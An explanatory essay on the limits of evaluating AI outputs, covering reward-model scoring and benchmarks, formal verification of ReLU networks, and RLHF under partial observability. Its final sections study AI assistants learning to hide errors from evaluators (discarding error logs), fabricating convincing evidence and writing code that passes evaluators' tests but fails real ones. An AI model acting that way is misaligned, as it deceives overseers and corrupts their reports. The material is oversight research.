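With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a single prompt has 128,000² possible two-token replies, or about 16 billion. A computer that scored a million replies per second would need about four and a half hours to score them all. At the same speed, scoring every three-token reply would take 66 years, and scoring the roughly 10^51 ten-token replies would take more than 10^27 times the age of the universe.

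Some longer replies must tie even when scores are more precise. A 32-bit score has about 4.3 billion possible values, fewer than the number of two-token replies, and a 64-bit score has fewer possible values than there are four-token replies. So any reward model whose scores have a fixed number of bits must give some replies the same score, however good the model is.

The complete table covers only one-token replies, and real replies are much longer than even ten tokens. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes replies to general questions that average about 40 tokens in a concise version and more than 350 in a detailed one.

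### Whether short replies represent long ones

A reward model trained on long replies may have learned little about short ones. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete replies can give an unfinished reply any score. The training loss contains only the scores of complete replies, so the score of an unfinished reply does not affect it.

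The theorem doesn't apply directly to the word "love" in answer to a request for one word, since that is a complete reply. But the reasoning extends to any reply unlike those in the training data, and probably few people have compared code fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The theorem also doesn't show that such scores are arbitrary in practice. A network uses the same weights for every reply, so what it learns from long replies also affects its scores for short ones. Researchers have to test whether the patterns in one-token scores extend to long replies.

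Christian and colleagues made a start with a search method first developed to find text that breaks language models' safety training. The method begins with a string of fixed length and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the score's gradient to raise or lower the score. Many of the patterns recurred. Strings of code scored low whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, and replies that called the question subjective scored high in both cases.

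Some of the best strings scored far above any answer in the one-token lists. For the small Gemma model, one form of "LOVE" scored 4.562 alone, but "LOVE" between two markers for bold type scored 9.047. Longer replies can therefore score higher than the best one-token reply. The search proves that a reply with a certain score exists, because anyone can score it again, but it cannot prove that no other reply scores higher. The researchers did not formally test how framing affects longer replies. Christian and colleagues call the agreement between short and long replies preliminary evidence in their 2026 follow-up.

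### Benchmarks of paired replies

For replies of ordinary length, researchers test a reward model on a sample. They collect prompts, each with a good reply and a bad one, and count how often the model scores the good reply higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

If a strong language model writes the good reply in every pair and a weak one writes the bad reply, a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues designed their 2024 benchmark to prevent this. GPT-4o wrote both replies for most of its roughly 1,300 prompts. In mathematics and coding, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. In general chat, they inserted factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results.

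They then produced each reply in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. A comparison is easy if the correct reply has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. Of the nearly 40 reward models they tested, these four show how much the results varied (percentage of pairs correct):

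| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, getting only 28.4% right in mathematics and 30.7% in coding. The second model in the table is also one of the ten models whose tokens Christian and colleagues scored. These results are for models from 2024 and are now mainly useful for showing how a low accuracy can arise.

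### What an accuracy near 50% shows

The Skywork model's scores contain some information about which reply is correct, despite the 46.6% result. When the two replies had the same style, the model got almost three quarters of the pairs right. Its accuracy rose when the correct reply had the more elaborate style and fell when the wrong reply did, which suggests that elaborate style often raised the score more than correctness did.

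Suppose that a correct reply scores 1 point more than a wrong reply in the same style, and that Markdown formatting adds 2 points. The reward model's accuracy is then 100% when the styles match and 0% when only the wrong reply has the formatting. But anyone who can see the formatting can subtract the 2 points and rank every pair correctly. Training a language model on the raw scores doesn't include this correction, so the formatting bonus can still do harm.

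An average near 50% can also come from results far from 50%. The overall figures for this benchmark are plain averages of the scores in mathematics, coding, chat and safety. Since the Skywork model got only about 30% of the hard comparisons right in mathematics and coding, it must have averaged about 64% in chat and safety. Its 28.4% in mathematics is itself evidence of separation, as an AUROC well below 0.5 would be.

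Style doesn't explain every failure. The Nemotron model scores correctness and verbosity separately, so style should interfere much less with its correctness score. Liu and colleagues plotted these scores and found a clear gap between good and bad replies only in the safety domain. In mathematics and coding, the two groups overlapped heavily. This overlap is better evidence of a real weakness than the hard accuracy alone, though only for one reward model on one collection of replies.

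The benchmark counts a tie as a mistake, so a reward model that gave every reply the same score would get 0%, even though its scores are only as uninformative as a coin flip. Limited precision can therefore lower accuracy by creating ties. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to one that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Both scores round to 4.46875 in bfloat16, so the benchmark would count this correct ranking as a mistake. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

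Unlike the complete table, a benchmark also has sampling error. The coding part has only 228 prompts, so chance can move the measured accuracy several percentage points in either direction. A reward model that scores 50% may therefore still have a small real ability to rank the replies.

Chance accuracy varies by benchmark. RewardBench 2, the successor to the leaderboard that supplied the ten models, has 1,865 cases in six subsets. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each case outside the ties subset has one good reply and three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. An accuracy of 50% there means that the good reply scored highest in half the cases. In the other half, it may still have outscored two of the three bad replies, so the share of good-bad pairs in the right order could be from 50% to 83%. *Beyond Rubrics* studied language models as judges on the 1,763 cases outside the ties subset,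 using 500 to improve the judges' instructions and the rest for testing.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model will train a language model well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. Liu and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.55 between scores on their own benchmark and the performance of trained language models, but it was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark is a good guide for choosing the best of several finished replies. It also reports that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training, since the outcome also depends on the training setup.

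## Proving a claim about every input to a small neural network

A computer can't score every real number the way it can score all 128,000 one-token replies. A proof can still cover every real input to a neural network if the network behaves in only finitely many different ways, as networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) do. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

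For example, take a network with one input and two such units, whose score is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It gives x and −x the same score for every real number x, and two cases are enough to prove it:

1. If x is at least 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0. So f(x) = x + 0 = x, and f(−x) = 0 + x = x.
2. If x is below 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x. So f(x) = 0 − x = −x, and f(−x) = −x + 0 = −x.

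There is a shorter proof, because f(−x) is the same sum as f(x) with its two terms swapped. But splitting into cases also works for networks with no visible symmetry.

Suppose the misleading class mirrors the honest one, so that it contains −x whenever the honest class contains x. Every honest output then has the same score as some misleading output, so f cannot separate the classes perfectly. Showing that f carries no information about the class also requires an assumption about probabilities. If −x is as common among misleading outputs as x is among honest ones, the scores have the same distribution in both classes, and any rule that uses only the score has an advantage of 0. But if honest outputs are usually near 1 and misleading ones usually near −5, their scores are usually near 1 and near 5 respectively, which makes the classes easy to tell apart. The proof also covers only f, and a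 scorer that returns x itself would separate positive outputs from negative ones perfectly.

### Comparing two copies of a network

The same idea works for other pairs of classes. Let T be a rule that turns each output x of one class into a counterpart T(x) in the other, as T(x) = −x does for mirror images. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove claims about a network, can run one copy of the network on x and another on T(x). The claim to prove is that for every x in some region,

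|f(x) − f(T(x))| ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in the region for which the two scores differ by more than τ. The claim is true if no counterexample exists.

The classes can still be separable when the tolerance is small. If every honest output scores 0 and every misleading one scores 0.001, the claim holds with τ = 0.001, yet a threshold of 0.0005 separates the classes perfectly. The claim is more useful when the scores are spread out, because an output and its counterpart can fall on different sides of a threshold only if the output scores within τ of it. So if T turns the honest distribution into the misleading one, the advantage at any threshold is at most the share of honest outputs that score within τ of that threshold.

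One collision is enough to refute perfect separation, and anyone can check it by running the network twice. Testing pairs cannot prove the claim about every x, because even a million pairs with nearly equal scores would leave infinitely many untested.

### Splitting, bounding and pruning

Each ReLU has two phases, active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. (At exactly 0 the two phases agree.) Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce those phases are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming can then determine whether any of those inputs is a counterexample. Doing this for every combination of phases covers every input.

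A network with n units has up to 2^n combinations. The two-unit network has four, but only two can occur, because x and −x can't both be positive or both be negative. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. A query about two copies of that network involves 600 units and up to about 4 × 10^180 combinations.

Verifiers therefore try to rule out most combinations without examining them. They first calculate lower and upper bounds on each unit's input over the whole region. A unit whose lower bound is positive is always active, and one whose upper bound is negative is always inactive, so the verifier needs to consider only one case for each. It then bounds the network's output in the same way. If these bounds don't prove the claim, the verifier splits the region in two, either by fixing an undecided unit as active or inactive or by dividing the range of an input,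 and tries again on each part. This method is called branch and bound.

The simplest bounds are intervals. If x is between −1 and 1, each of the two units returns something between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The claim that f(x) is at most 1.5 is therefore true, but the interval bounds can't prove it, because they allow for both units returning 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. If we split the region at 0, one unit always returns 0 in each half, so interval arithmetic proves that f(x) is at most 1.

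Linear bounds can prove the claim without splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above the line (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, which is the exact maximum of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Even these better bounds fail on the query about two copies. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, the bounds show only that f(x) and f(−x) are both between 0 and 1, so their difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Dividing the region into 20 pieces of width 0.1 proves that the scores differ by at most 0.1, but no number of pieces brings the bound down to 0. To reach 0, the verifier has to track how the copies are related. On the half where x is positive, both scores equal x, so subtracting them gives exactly 0.

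*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this. A zonotope is a geometric shape that records linear relations between a network's values. The method uses one zonotope for each copy of the network and a third for the difference between them, and updates all three layer by layer. In an example where two identical copies receive the same input, the third zonotope stays at 0, which proves that the outputs are equal. Separate bounds on the two copies are too loose to prove this.

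### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs described the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs were scores for possible advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". Together the networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes.

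Reluplex, their algorithm, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It gives every unit a provisional value, even if the values are inconsistent, and then repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit several times. Katz and colleagues demonstrated this on the two-unit network f, looking for an input between 0 and 1 with a score of at least 0.5. With every value starting at 0, the algorithm raises the score to 0.5, then the first unit's output, then that unit's input, and then x. Finally it sets the second unit's input to −0.5, and everything is consistent without a single split. (The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input, but by its own equations that is true only when the input isn't negative.)

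The aircraft networks took much longer. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. Another property took about 11 minutes per network. For a third, the program ran for 11 hours and found an input where a network's output differed from the lookup table's, a fault that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues also used two copies of a network to check whether similar inputs give similar outputs everywhere in the input space, but could prove this only for small networks.

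They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed input is easy, since one only has to run the network. To show that finding one can be hard, they translated a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three statements of which at least one must be true. If true is 1 and false is 0, then

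1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

is 1 when at least one of the three statements is true and 0 when none is. The sum over all the clauses equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that answered every such query quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This is a result about the worst case, and many particular queries are easy.

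### What current verifiers can do

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The July 2026 competition had thirteen tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results. Three tools solved all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. These are some of its results:

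| Networks | Parameters | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | not listed | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Size alone does not predict difficulty well. The VGG16 queries concern small changes to particular images, which may leave most units' phases fixed. Four tools also solved all 100 queries built from 3-SAT formulas, which had up to 100 variables. The organisers chose the 60 queries in the third row to include hard cases, and the best tool failed to solve 22 of them.

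The vision transformers were tiny but hard to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply computed values together and use smooth functions such as softmax, so no finite set of phases makes them linear. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries. This is weak evidence that it is better at transformers, because the benchmark excluded most queries with counterexamples, and a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

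Such errors matter because a reported proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that another program could check. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers on the main benchmarks, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

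*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to certify that its next token stays the same when its input representation changes slightly. With a safety factor of 1.5 on the bounds, the method certified 54% of 50 inputs for changes within a radius of 0.002, but tests contradicted some certificates. Raising the factor to 2 removed the contradictions and reduced the share certified to 40%. Because this factor rests on experiments rather than a mathematical derivation, the certificates are good evidence but not strict proofs.

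Queries about several copies of a network are becoming more common. A new file format for the 2026 competition lets one query refer to more than one network, or to the same network more than once. Some of the queries about database and video-streaming networks concern monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output. Like the claim about x and T(x), this is a claim about pairs of inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 queries in that group.

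Other tools prove that two programs compute the same function. Developers need such proofs because they often rewrite a model for different software or spread it over many processors. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes tools that rewrite one version's formulas step by step into the other's, much as reordering two terms turns f(−x) into f(x). These proofs can cover large models because they don't divide the inputs into cases. But they compare two versions of one model on the same input, so they can't show whether the model scores honest and misleading outputs alike.

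### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The reward models in the one-token experiments are transformers with up to 27 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as VGG16. Faster computers won't make proofs about models this large practical if each additional unit can double the number of cases to check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network computes its answers, have therefore tried to use what they learn to shorten proofs.

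*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies one-layer transformers that return the largest of several numbers. If a model receives four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 possible sequences, about 17 million, and the simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all of them. If researchers have discovered that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it, they can instead bound the weights for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, check the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and combine the worst results. This takes far fewer steps, but the guarantee is weaker because the worst results may never occur together in the same sequence.

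Gross and colleagues built several proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the model. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs shorter, and that explanations closer to what the model does give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations. If a short proof gives a tight bound, the explanation behind it is probably simple and accurate.

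Gross and colleagues tested the method only on this toy task, and Wu and colleagues (2024) later applied it to another, group operations, which are a kind of abstract arithmetic. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst possible error, and these errors add up until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest using typical errors instead, but that would give an estimate, not a proof. Their bounds also set a minimum on a model's accuracy, whereas showing that a scorer fails requires a maximum.

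### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. The proof that f(x) = f(−x) still holds with rounding, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their rounded sum. The order can matter when adding three numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. If a network added three units' outputs in one order for honest outputs and in the reverse order for their counterparts, the scores would be provably equal in real arithmetic, but on a computer they could differ in the last digit and reveal the class.

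An attacker can exploit this. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the precision of the arithmetic or the order of operations and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. A proof about real numbers therefore guarantees nothing about the running program unless it also accounts for rounding. Because the networks were deliberately malicious, the result doesn't show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks.

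One remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that tools for this scale poorly, while verifiers for idealised networks can handle more than a million units for some properties.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output missed the output constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

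### Defining the classes

Before a verifier can start, someone has to describe the relevant inputs mathematically. This is easy for aircraft, since "distant and much slower" translates into limits on distance and speed, but nobody has a comparable description of a misleading answer.

Researchers have a way to work around this for text, used in 1,080 queries in the 2026 competition. The queries concern two small networks that classify sentences, one of them built to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions. The verifier had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all the queries, proving 418 and finding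 counterexamples to 662.

These results are hard to interpret for real sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording of the sentence may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it.

A second network can also define the class. One group of competition queries uses a generator network that produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises every version the generator can produce within a given range. Six tools solved all 72 queries. The proofs cover the generator's images whether or not they resemble real handwriting.

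For honest and misleading reports, the rule T could be a simple edit, such as replacing "the tests pass" with "the tests fail". A verifier might one day prove that this edit never changes a reward model's score by more than 0.01. But the edit makes an honest report misleading only if the tests passed, and the text of the report doesn't show whether they did.

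## An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Any scorer that reads only the text of a report gives "All tests pass" the same verdict whether or not the tests passed. The same is true whenever two behaviours leave the evaluator with the same evidence. If O(a) is what the evaluator observes after behaviour a, and the verdict is a function g of that observation, then O(a) = O(b) implies g(O(a)) = g(O(b)). An evaluator who decides partly at random is still equally likely to approve either behaviour.

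The argument covers every possible scorer of the observation, so a more capable evaluator does no better. But the observation has to include everything the evaluator uses. Two logs may end with the same line but differ earlier. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model that considers only the current observation cannot distinguish some situations that it could tell apart by using the history.

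### A failed installation that looks like no attempt

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied how an evaluator's partial view affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare behaviours, a reward model learns from their choices, and an AI system learns to score high. In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log, which always shows a successful installation. If the installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the assistant has added an instruction that discards errors. If it has, the log shows only that the drivers are installed, just as it would if the assistant had not tried to install CUDA.

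Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1 and installing CUDA earns 10. A visible failure earns −5, and a hidden one earns −(5 + r), where r is how much the evaluator dislikes the hiding. Suppose r = 1. The return, G, is the total reward for everything that happened.

What the evaluator believes after reading each log can be written as a matrix, B. Each row is a log, each column is a possible history, and each entry is the probability that the evaluator gives to that history. Here is the matrix for an evaluator who thinks a log that shows only the drivers is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, with the returns underneath. (The full example has three more histories, in which the assistant never installs the drivers.)

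| | Stopped after drivers | Hidden failure | Visible failure | Success, normal logging | Success, errors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log: drivers only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log: drivers, then an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log: drivers and CUDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True return, G | 1 | −5 | −4 | 11 | 11 |
| Apparent return, G_obs | −2 | −2 | −4 | 11 | 11 |

The apparent return is the return that the evaluator expects after reading the log. For the first log it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A visible failure has a true and apparent return of −4, while a hidden failure has a true return of −5 and an apparent return of −2. Hiding the error therefore lowers the true return by 1 and raises the apparent return by 2.

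If the evaluator gives probability p to a hidden failure, the drivers-only log has an apparent return of 1 − p(5 + r). This is higher than −4 whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). When r = 1, that threshold is 5/6, so hiding a failure gives a higher apparent return unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that the log hides one.

Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if people had seen everything. If comparisons are unlimited and each history always produces the same log, RLHF trains the assistant to maximise the average apparent return. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Attempting the installation with normal logging gives an average return of 3.5, both true and apparent. Discarding errors lowers the true average to 3 but raises the apparent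 average to 4.5, so training selects it. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The paper names two ways this training can go wrong. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) shows deceptive inflation relative to another if the evaluator overestimates it by more on average and its apparent return is higher. Discarding errors meets this definition, since the evaluator overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average, compared with zero for normal logging. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

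A policy shows overjustification relative to another policy if the evaluator underestimates it by less on average but its true return is lower. For example, suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a drivers-only log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but this evaluator estimates that return at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA install with normal logging returns −2.5 on average, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Training therefore selects the attempt, which usually fails and mainly serves to show the evaluator that the assistant isn't hiding a failure.

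Theorem 4.5 of the paper applies when each history always produces the same observations. Under this condition, a policy that maximises apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximises true return but not apparent return. This follows because apparent return equals true return plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first policy has higher apparent return and lower true return, so it must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. Higher overestimation together with higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with lower true return is overjustification.

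The theorem describes what goes wrong when training selects a worse policy, but it doesn't prove that training will select one. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is above 5/6, ordinary RLHF selects normal logging, which is the best policy. If the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion helps. Stopping is the best policy in that case, but attempting the installation and discarding errors always looks better to the evaluator, because the log shows CUDA if the attempt succeeds and is the same as for stopping if it fails.

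All of this assumes the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed whatever the assistant does. An evaluator who knew that this assistant always discards errors would read every drivers-only log as a failure. Lang and colleagues show that the apparent and true averages are equal if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, conditions they call unrealistic.

### What the feedback leaves undetermined

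Developers who knew the matrix B could try to correct for it. Theorem 5.2 gives the limit of what they could learn, even with unlimited comparisons. Another return function fits the feedback exactly as well as the true one if and only if it equals G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions:

1. B·G′ = 0, so adding G′ changes no apparent return. Mathematicians call the set of all such G′ the kernel of B.
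2. G′ comes from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along each history.

The functions that meet both conditions form a linear subspace, which the paper calls the ambiguity. The constant is harmless because it raises every policy's return equally, but G′ can change which policy is best.

For the five histories in the table, the second condition excludes nothing, because each history has an ending with its own reward. The first condition requires G′ to average 0 in every row, so G′ must have the form (a, −a, 0, b, −b) for any numbers a and b. Taking a = 0 and b = −20 changes the returns from (1, −5, −4, 11, 11) to (1, −5, −4, −9, 31). The apparent returns of the three logs are still −2, −4 and 11, so people would make the same choices with the same probabilities. But if CUDA installs successfully half the time, the average return is now −6.5 for normal logging and 13 for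 discarding errors. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs perfectly could still conclude that it should hide errors.

The ambiguity disappears in the paper's second example, where the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. Normal logging records only errors here, so a quiet success leaves the same log as stopping after Python, but feedback on other logs supplies the missing information. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, and the feedback shows that trying NumPy first and failing is worth −1, while installing Python and then failing is worth 0. The difference between the two failures means Python is worth 1, so installing Python and stopping is also worth 1. If the evaluator gives probability 0.9 to a quiet success and the ambiguous log has an apparent return of 5.5, then 0.9 × (value of quiet success) + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, and a quiet success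 is worth 6. This works only if Python is worth the same in every history, which the second condition guarantees.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three of them, but in the fourth the resulting policy still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicts that ambiguity remains there too.

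### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

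For the first task, the researchers trained one language model with a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. People then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether they came from before or after training:

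| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and their time on the programs rose slightly, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

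Other researchers later examined the code and found that neither reward model had received the passage in the question-answering task, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The language model was given only the start of each passage during training. The researchers had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that more than 85% of them contained too little information to settle the question.

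A reward model that isn't given the passage scores the same question, answers and argument identically, whether the passage makes the first answer correct or the second. It can still use clues in the wording, since some answers are more plausible than others, but it can't check a quotation. Training therefore rewarded arguments for sounding right, and the language model usually couldn't have found the right answer anyway. The experiment shows what can happen when the scorer lacks the information needed to judge correctness, but it is weak evidence that RLHF makes models misleading when the scorer has that information.

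The critics also repeated the training that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model, full passages for both models, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to just over 70%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. The missing passages therefore explain most of the lost accuracy, but not the whole pattern. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other reward model.

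The original team replied that they left out the passage on purpose, to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long article, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. That is reasonable to study, but the paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention the omission. The human error rates are still valid measurements. The people had the passage, and their difficulty was finding the relevant part in three minutes. More time or better tools could have helped them, but not the reward models, which didn't have the passage.

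The programming result doesn't depend on the missing passages, although the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. The programming reward has a simpler flaw. It is the same for every program that passes the two tests, whether or not the program is correct. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which supports the view that the flawed rewards caused much of the problem.

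### Modelling what the evaluator believes

One remedy is to work out what evaluators thought they were approving. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know about the mistake, they can count the approval as evidence that people like grasping rather than a hand in front of a ball.

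The correction depends on getting the evaluator's beliefs right. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though how small depends on the matrix. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 0.1, so the ambiguous log's apparent return is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Developers who assumed a probability of 0.05 would calculate the return of a quiet success as (1.5 − 0.95)/0.05 = 11, when it is really 6.

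It is also unrealistic to assume that people assign a probability to every possible history of a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The evaluator has a belief about how strongly each feature is present, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the features' strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature.

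The feedback then determines the returns if the evaluator's beliefs, across all observations, span the combinations of features that can occur. If every video makes people believe either that the hand is near the ball and grasping it, or that it is doing neither, the feedback determines only the combined value of the two features. Adding a video that makes people believe the hand is near the ball but not grasping it allows the two values to be determined separately.

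Nobody has a list of the features that people use, but Lang and Forré prove that a different model of the evaluator can be good enough. That model must be able to represent every return function and feedback pattern that the true model allows, and feedback must leave no ambiguity within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and whether those features can substitute for human ones is an open empirical question.

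### Giving the evaluator more to observe

In the CUDA example, showing the evaluator the assistant's commands as well as the log would remove the ambiguity, provided the evaluator read them correctly. Discarding errors requires a visible addition to the command, so all five histories would look different. But complete records can run to thousands of lines, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators struggled with a single passage. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations of the complete record with many partial ones, which take less effort.

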